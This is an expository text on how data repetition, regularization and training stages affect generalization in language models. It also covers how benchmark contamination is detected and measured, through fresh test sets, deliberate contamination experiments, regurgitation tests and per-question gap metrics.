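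The experiment needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so Nakkiran and colleagues produced 6 million similar ones with a generative model and labelled them with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. They trained one network on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs and an identical network on 5 million for one epoch. They then compared the networks' soft-error, which is one minus the probability given to the correct class. They stopped when the network that reused data got fewer than 1% of its training images wrong, because after that it hardly changes while the other network keeps improving.

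The paired networks performed similarly across architectures, from plain fully connected networks to modern convolutional ones. Among 500 randomly generated convolutional networks, the difference within a pair was often no more than three percentage points, although one network in each pair had trained on a hundred times as many different images.

More data, the usual recommendation for a large gap, barely helped these networks when the number of updates was held fixed. A larger dataset lowered test error mainly because training could continue for longer before the network had fitted everything. The comparison also helps explain why architectures with zero training error differ so much on new images. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a much larger fully connected one that can represent every function the first can. Both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but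 the convolutional network did much better on the test set. It also learned faster on fresh data, where neither network could gain anything by memorizing.

The harm from reusing data is not always small. It was larger with little data or without data augmentation, and it was large in a linear regression with 20 examples in 1,000 dimensions. It also depends on the measure. The ResNet whose soft-error stayed close to its twin's diverged drastically in test cross-entropy, because repeated training kept enlarging the weights and made the network overconfident. People track cross-entropy in language models, so these image results don't establish how much repetition harms those models.

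### When the text repeats

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how repeating training data affects validation loss. Most earlier large language models had trained for a single epoch, but developers expected to run short of text. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. When they trained their largest model for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, its final validation loss was only 0.5% higher than when they trained it for one epoch on 178 billion.

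They summarized the results in a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth. If $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ the number of repetitions after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

$$D' = U + U R^*\big(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\big), \qquad R^* \approx 15.$$

Repeating a dataset a few times is worth almost as much as adding the same amount of new text, but no number of repetitions makes the dataset worth more than new text about 16 times its size. The table applies the formula to models with 2.8 billion parameters that each processed 55 billion tokens in total. It also gives their scores on two sets of science questions, scaled so that 0 is the score expected from guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

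| Epochs | Unique tokens | Value relative to all-fresh text | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 billion | 100% | 44.5 | 83.2 |
| 4 | 14 billion | 93% | 44.3 | 81.9 |
| 14 | 4 billion | 69% | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| 44 | 1.25 billion | 34% | 28.9 | 59.3 |

Training loss ranks language models trained on repeated data in the wrong order. Models with fewer unique tokens had lower training loss because they overfitted, so Muennighoff and colleagues reported held-out loss instead. After the first epoch, each batch contains text the model has already trained on, so the logged loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new text, and the gap between training and held-out loss returns.

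Under the formula, extra epochs can stop helping but can't raise held-out loss. In the experiments, held-out loss did rise partway through some runs, including the 44-epoch ones. The researchers left out most such runs when fitting the formula, and they suspected that better regularization would prevent these increases.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model one can get from 200 million tokens with no limit on computing power. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, training for too many epochs raised held-out loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best weight decay for both models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. When weight decay, learning rate and epochs were tuned together, held-out loss fell steadily with model size and followed $3.43 + 0.05/N^{1.02}$, where $N$ is the number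 of parameters in billions. Under this formula, a larger model could approach a loss of 3.43 but not beat it.

Averaging the outputs of several models did beat it. As the number of 300-million-parameter models grew, the fitted curve for held-out loss approached 3.34. That limit fell to 3.27 when each model trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than would be best for a model used alone. The members of the better ensemble had each overfitted more, so choosing them by their individual held-out loss would have led to the wrong settings. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination. That estimate compares the limits of fitted curves rather than the losses of trained models, and it is for 200 million tokens of training data, which is very little by current standards.

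Strong regularization helps only when data is scarce. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it raised loss at every compute budget when models saw each text once. With 100 million unique tokens, a weight decay of 1.0 became the best of the settings they tried at a budget of about $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, and with 400 million tokens this took more than ten times as much computation. The best weight decay depends on how often the text repeats.

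### Choosing the held-out text

Held-out loss has recently become a public measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of these losses, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

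METR fitted two straight lines to language models' losses on one company's code, rather than on the training mixture. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If newer models train on a larger share of code, their loss on code can fall faster than their loss on other text.

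Changes in tokenizer also make losses harder to compare between models, a problem raised in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If two models each have a total loss of 250 on the same document, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25, even though they predict the document equally well.

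The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Commenting on METR's analysis, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep slope partly reflects catching up and is a poor guide to the future.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, avoid the tokenizer problem by measuring compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a document in fewer bits, and the better the predictions, the shorter the file. The ideal length in bits is the document's total loss divided by $\ln 2$. Their compression rate is this length as a share of the original size of $n$ bytes:

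$$\text{CR} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{total loss}/\ln 2}{8n}.$$

If the document in the example has 1,000 bytes, both models have a compression rate of 4.5%, whatever their tokenizers.

One study tested 80 models on 7,000 newly published texts in 14 categories, collected in July 2026. New text is less likely than old benchmark questions to have been in the training data, though a model may still have trained on copies of it. The set has to be replaced regularly because later models can train on it. A fixed private set like OpenAI's makes it easier to compare models released years apart, but outsiders can't check it.

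Total model size accounted for about 92% of the variation in compression rate, but comparisons between models of similar size still depend on the choice of text. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B have nearly the same average over the 14 categories, 6.79% and 6.80%, but Llama compresses news better (8.01% against 8.61%) and Qwen compresses C++ code better (3.63% against 3.94%). Across the 80 models, performance on code is almost unrelated to performance on news after controlling for overall compression.

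### What equal loss leaves out

Models that compress data better also tend to perform better on other tasks. Tan and colleagues compared how well 80 base models compressed scientific papers and code with their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Base models have been pretrained but haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. The rank correlation between compression rate and accuracy was −0.88, so models with lower rates, meaning better compression, usually scored higher.

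Training after pretraining can greatly change a language model's performance while its pretraining loss stays fixed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. He still considers loss an excellent research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

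In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress loss does not capture. For 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he used the base model's loss and the release date to predict the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace would remain if pretraining loss stopped falling.

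Ivanov got similar results from web text, code and miscellaneous text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of code distorts its curve. But he warns that the estimate may not apply to the leading closed models. It may also fail if developers capped loss and put all their effort into later training. Developers could also game a cap, since a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

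### Fine-tuning under changed rules

The effects of later training have to be measured on tasks, and the result depends on whether the test keeps the training rules. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which lowers next-token loss on worked answers. They used two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the changed test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and left or right directions in the test.

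The table gives accuracy in percent under the changed rules. Each task had one version described in text and one with images.

| Task | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

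Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy in all four cases, and reinforcement learning raised it. Testing on new card deals under the old rule could not have shown this difference, because a model that always counts a king as 10 gets those deals right.

The title overstates the contrast. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already received some supervised fine-tuning, and it failed without that step because the model did not follow the required answer format. The gains in the card game were also small, and accuracy stayed at 15% or below.

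Later work traces much of the failure to the training examples. The prompts in the card game stated how to count the face cards, but the rule was the same every time, so a model could ignore it and still fit every answer. The CoinRun agent could ignore the coin in the same way. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) varied the instructions during supervised fine-tuning, and the models then followed new variants well. Training on step-by-step reasoning also helped them with harder versions of the tasks, such as card games with five cards instead of four.

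In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that part of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from restoring performance lost during supervised fine-tuning. On a changed version of the card game, it raised a supervised fine-tuned Llama model's accuracy from 8.97% to 15.38%, recovering much of the loss. When a model had severely overfitted during supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not fully restore its performance.

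## Comparing public benchmark scores with scores on fresh items

Unlike the researchers in the card-game and navigation experiments, outsiders who compare language models usually don't know what the models trained on, so they can't compute a training error. They also can't assume that a public benchmark was held out, because its questions and answers are on the web, where developers collect training text. The term for test items appearing in the training data is "contamination".

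When a model's training data are unknown, a common way to estimate the generalization gap is to write new questions of the same kind as the public ones and compare the two scores. Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions it trained on and 80% of similar questions it did not. If all the public questions were in its training data, the public score is a training score, and the 15-point drop on the new questions is the within-distribution gap. If none were, both scores are test scores and the expected drop is zero. If half were, the expected public score is 87.5% and the drop is 7.5 points. The drop can therefore serve as an estimate of the gap, but its size also depends on the share of public questions that leaked into the training data.

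### Four causes of a drop

Leaked items are only one of the possible causes:

- **Leaked items.** The model trained on some public questions and does better on them as a result. Storing a question does not always help to answer it, though. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work by Magar and Schwartz in which models memorized test items without their answers changing. Developers who search their data for copied strings can also miss leaks, because paraphrased questions escape the search and still raise scores.
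- **Training aimed at the benchmark.** Developers can train on thousands of similar problems, or choose among versions of a model by benchmark score, without any test item leaking. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a model that has trained on 10,000 school mathematics problems and can solve the next one by following a familiar pattern. A model that has trained on three might have to reason.
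- **Harder new items.** The fresh questions may be more difficult or the grading stricter. Public benchmarks can have faulty grading too: in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the company gave flawed tests as well as leakage as reasons for dropping a coding benchmark.
- **Chance.** At 80% accuracy, with about 1,200 questions in each set, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so a drop of less than three points means little.

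Chance affects scores more when the fresh items are variants of one another. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in GSM-Symbolic that models did worse on school mathematics problems when only the numbers changed. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test on 2026 models with 1,000 questions, made by filling each of 100 templates with ten sets of numbers. It computed its error bars by resampling templates, because questions from the same template form a group, like DROP's questions about one passage. It found that the 2024 observations no longer describe the leading models.

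Even a little leakage can lower a model's loss on the test set. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, to pretraining text. A single copy brought the loss on those problems below the estimated minimum for models trained without them. Other researchers have doubted that models memorize text after one exposure, and the paper does not resolve the disagreement.

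### GSM1k

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a fresh counterpart. Human annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a specified number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem, and the researchers discarded it if the answers disagreed. The researchers also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 of the original 2,108.

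GSM1k's creators checked in several ways whether its problems were as difficult as GSM8K's. When annotators had to find the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. With so few people, the standard error of that difference is about 0.4, so the new problems could still be somewhat harder or easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K and so cannot include its problems, did about equally well on both sets. But these models are so weak that they solve few problems from either set, so their similar scores are poor evidence that the sets are equally difficult.

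Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size, which is unlikely to be chance. The leading models' scores dropped little or not at all, and Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. These results are stronger evidence about difficulty than the human tests, because harder problems should also have lowered the scores of other models with similar accuracy.

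A model whose score drops on new problems may still be able to solve many of them. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept test data out of the training set for that model only. They think it more likely that capable models learn to solve such problems even if their training data included the test.

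Models usually assign higher probability to text they trained on, so the probability each model gave the GSM8K test set was used to separate leakage from other causes. The rank correlation between this probability and the drop in score on fresh items was 0.36 ($p = 0.03$), which suggests that leakage explains part of the drop. But Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, gave the test text a fairly low probability. It had trained with a reward model that may have passed on information about correct solutions. The Llemma models gave the text a high probability and their scores hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data.

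### A deliberately contaminated model

Researchers can measure the effect of leakage more directly by causing it. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) fine-tuned the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B until it had memorized 200 questions from SciQ, a public set of science questions. They tested it on those questions and on 100 held-out ones, and compared its scores with those of the same model before fine-tuning.

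| Model | 200 memorized or public questions | 100 fresh questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, before fine-tuning | 0.625 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, after memorizing | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The original model had not been through this fine-tuning, so its drop of 0.10 estimates how much harder the fresh questions are for it. Subtracting that from 0.26 leaves an estimated 0.16 due to memorization. The small model ranked above gpt-4o-mini, a much more capable OpenAI model, on the public questions but below it on the fresh ones.

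The 0.16 is a rough figure. If the four scores are independent, its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.31, though the interval is probably narrower because both models answered the same questions. The figure also depends on the comparison model, and using gpt-4o-mini's drop as the baseline would raise the part attributed to memorization to about 0.22. The original Qwen model may also have memorized some of the questions, since Apartsin and Aperstein assume that SciQ is in the pretraining data of current models. If so, the 0.16 covers only the memorization that fine-tuning added.

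Fine-tuning on the 200 public questions also raised the score on the fresh ones, from 0.53 to 0.74. The model gained 0.375 on the public set, and 0.21 of that carried over to questions it had not trained on. The drop from the public score to the fresh score measures only the remaining 0.165.

### Models that write out the test

Neither GSM1k nor the likelihood test can show that a particular question was in a model's training data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for more direct evidence in four base models from Chinese developers, using 20 benchmarks. They gave each model several solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation, then let it continue past its answer until it reached a length limit. A base model normally goes on to write more questions in the same format. The researchers checked whether these matched test-set items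 that were not in the prompt.

Under their strict matching rule, an item counts as leaked only if the model writes out the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in a single item. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model has to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just a different program that works. The table gives the percentage of each test set that leaked by this rule.

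| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

When prompted with one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE model wrote out the next four in their original order, including a misspelling of "example" in the first. Given one OpenBookQA question, it produced 15 more from the test set, 14 of them complete matches. This is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the test set or a copy of it.

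WinoGrande is an exception. Its items come in pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence in its prompt can write the other without having trained on it. All four models had similar rates on WinoGrande.

A model may have trained on a question even when this test finds no match, because the model may not reproduce the question and the strict rule misses near-matches. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but can have different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced the questions for 98.8% of HumanEval+ items, but only 6.1% of the items counted as leaked under the strict rule.

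### The Anti-Hack score

Qin and colleagues then computed an "Anti-Hack score" for each benchmark by marking every leaked item wrong and keeping the total number of items unchanged. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. MiMo's average fell from 80.0 to 75.0, Hy3's from 79.9 to 78.6 and DeepSeek's from 78.0 to 76.5. Part of each drop, including about 0.5 of DeepSeek's 1.5 points, comes from WinoGrande, where matches are not evidence of leakage.

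Marking every leaked item wrong understates a model's ability, because the model may be able to solve problems that it has also memorized. If a share $L$ of the items leaked and the model could solve a share $p$ of all items unaided, its Anti-Hack score would be about $p(1-L)$ instead of $p$. A model that could solve every HumanEval problem unaided but had memorized 96.3% of them would score 3.7%.

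One can also use the published figures to calculate accuracy on the items that did not match, which is a less severe measure. The table shows the results for ERNIE, all in percent.

| Benchmark | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Highest possible Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on unmatched items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 100 (6 items) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 14.6 | 97 |
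| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 19.9 | about 86 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | 65.4 | 50 |

On GSM8K, ERNIE solved about 92% of the leaked items and 86% of the others, so most of its score may reflect real ability. On GPQA-Main, it solved 76% of the leaked items and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on all of GPQA-Main, so ERNIE's lead there probably comes from leakage. Some of the items counted as not leaked may have leaked without detection, which would inflate the scores on them. They may also differ in difficulty from the leaked items.

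The Anti-Hack score is therefore more useful as a limit on how much detected leaks could have contributed than as an estimate of ability. It also ranks models unfairly, because their highest possible scores differ. On GSM8K, the highest possible score was 19.9 for ERNIE and 99.2 for DeepSeek.

### Modified coding tasks

Qin and colleagues repeated a comparison by Lo and Lo (2026) on finished assistants and agents rather than base models. The comparison uses modified tasks instead of new ones. The original tasks come from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. According to the research group Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects involved, which limits contamination. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and tests to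 match.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi-K3.1-Pro dropped 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. Chance is unlikely to explain either drop. The standard error would be less than 7 points even if each model had attempted each task only once and the two sets of tasks were unrelated. It should be smaller here, because each model attempted every original task four times and every modified task twice, and the two sets are closely related.

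Qin and colleagues interpret the drops in score as possible overfitting to a specific benchmark, in which developers train models for a kind of task without using the test items. But the modified tasks may simply be harder, since an unusual requirement gives a model another way to fail. Scores from a model that finished training before DeepSWE existed would help distinguish these explanations, as scores from older models did for GSM1k.

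More specific evidence of leakage comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose grading rules are partly hidden. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four vocal ranges used by the hidden test. When the models worked on the tasks normally, an automatic judge found at least one hidden grading rule in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's reasoning on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3.

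A model could guess some of these rules, since vocal ranges in choral music are fairly standard. But Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), who first reported the behaviour, found that the model kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it, whereas a good guess about what the task required would have changed too.

### How a zero gap can hide contamination

A small drop doesn't prove that a model's scores are sound. If leaked items raise a public score by four points and the fresh items happen to be four points easier, the drop is zero. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that errors can also cancel within a single set of questions. The paper studies methods that change how a contaminated model generates text, meant to suppress memorized answers and recover the score the model would have had without the leak. Researchers usually judge these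 methods by comparing the model's average score with that of a clean version, and take a smaller gap to mean a better method.

Let $p_{\text{co}}(q)$ be the probability that the treated model solves question $q$, and $p_{\text{cl}}(q)$ the same probability for the clean model. Write $\Delta_q = p_{\text{co}}(q) - p_{\text{cl}}(q)$, and split the differences over all $N$ questions by sign:

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \max(\Delta_q, 0), \qquad \Delta^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \max(-\Delta_q, 0).$$

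$\Delta^+$ comes from questions whose scores are still inflated, and $\Delta^-$ from questions whose scores the method has lowered too far. The gap between the averages is $|\Delta^+ - \Delta^-|$, so it is zero whenever $\Delta^+ = \Delta^-$. Suppose the clean model solves every question with probability 0.5, and the treated model solves half of them with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. Both averages are 0.5, so the gap is zero even though the treated model is off by 0.3 on every question.

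The remedy is to take absolute values before averaging:

$$\text{A-PPG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q |\Delta_q| = \Delta^+ + \Delta^-.$$

This measure combines the gaps between the two models' probabilities of solving each question. It is 0.3 in the example, and it is zero only if the models are equally likely to solve each question.

A-PPG can be misleadingly small when the clean model is poor. Suppose the clean model never solves 900 of 1,000 questions and solves the other 100 with probability 0.8. A method that makes the treated model fail every question has an A-PPG of only 0.08. Hou and colleagues therefore group questions by the clean model's solve probability, average the gap within each group, and then average the groups. Here the group averages are 0 and 0.8, so the stratified measure is 0.4. Earlier methods recovered the clean model's performance much less well by this measure than by A-PPG.

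Solve probabilities are estimated from repeated answers, and averaging the absolute differences between models does not cancel the noise in those estimates. If two identical models each have a 50% chance of solving a question and answer it 50 times, their estimated probabilities will differ by about 0.08 on average. Comparing two separate sets of answers from the clean model gives a baseline for this noise.

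The per-question measure also requires the same question under two conditions. Researchers who contaminate a model on purpose can compare it with the clean original, and those who modify coding tasks can pair each task with its modified version. GSM8K and GSM1k have no such pairs, so researchers can only compare average scores.

### When contamination also raises other scores

A fresh test set can understate the effect of contamination if training on leaked items also improves performance on the fresh ones, as it did for the small model that memorized SciQ questions. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) found this on a larger scale in *GAPERON*. They trained a family of French and English language models, then continued training some of them, which they called Garlic, on a mixture that deliberately included benchmark test sets.

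The direct benefits of training on benchmark data were smaller than one might expect. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a training mixture with 16% benchmark data to match the overall level of Qwen2-7B, and it still missed some questions it had trained on hundreds of times. Godey and colleagues suggest the rest of the training text acted as regularization. With more than 75% benchmark data, the models memorized the tests, but their scores collapsed if the prompt differed slightly from the training format.

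They also tested the models on four benchmarks left out of the mixture. The table shows percent accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter version trained without test sets (Pepper) and for three Garlic versions, which differ in the share of benchmark data in the mixture.

| Left-out benchmark | Pepper | Garlic, 8% | Garlic, 16% | Garlic, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CareQA (health care) | 39.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
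| PROST (physical reasoning) | 32.8 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| ANLI (logical inference) | 40.5 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Accuracy on CareQA rose by up to 17 points, while accuracy on the other three changed much less. Someone using CareQA to check whether the Garlic models' high scores were real would have found a high score there too, and might have concluded that the models were uncontaminated. Contamination can therefore raise both public and fresh scores, and the drop between them shows only the part of the gain that does not carry over to the fresh items.

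Whether the CareQA gain counts as inflation depends on its source. The models may have learned facts from related questions in the test sets, which would be real knowledge however they acquired it. They may also just have become better at handling multiple-choice questions. Asking the CareQA questions without answer options would help to distinguish these explanations. The models' other abilities declined moderately. When another language model graded their stories from 1 to 5, scores for coherence, style and originality fell by about half a point at 50% benchmark data, while grammar scores hardly changed.
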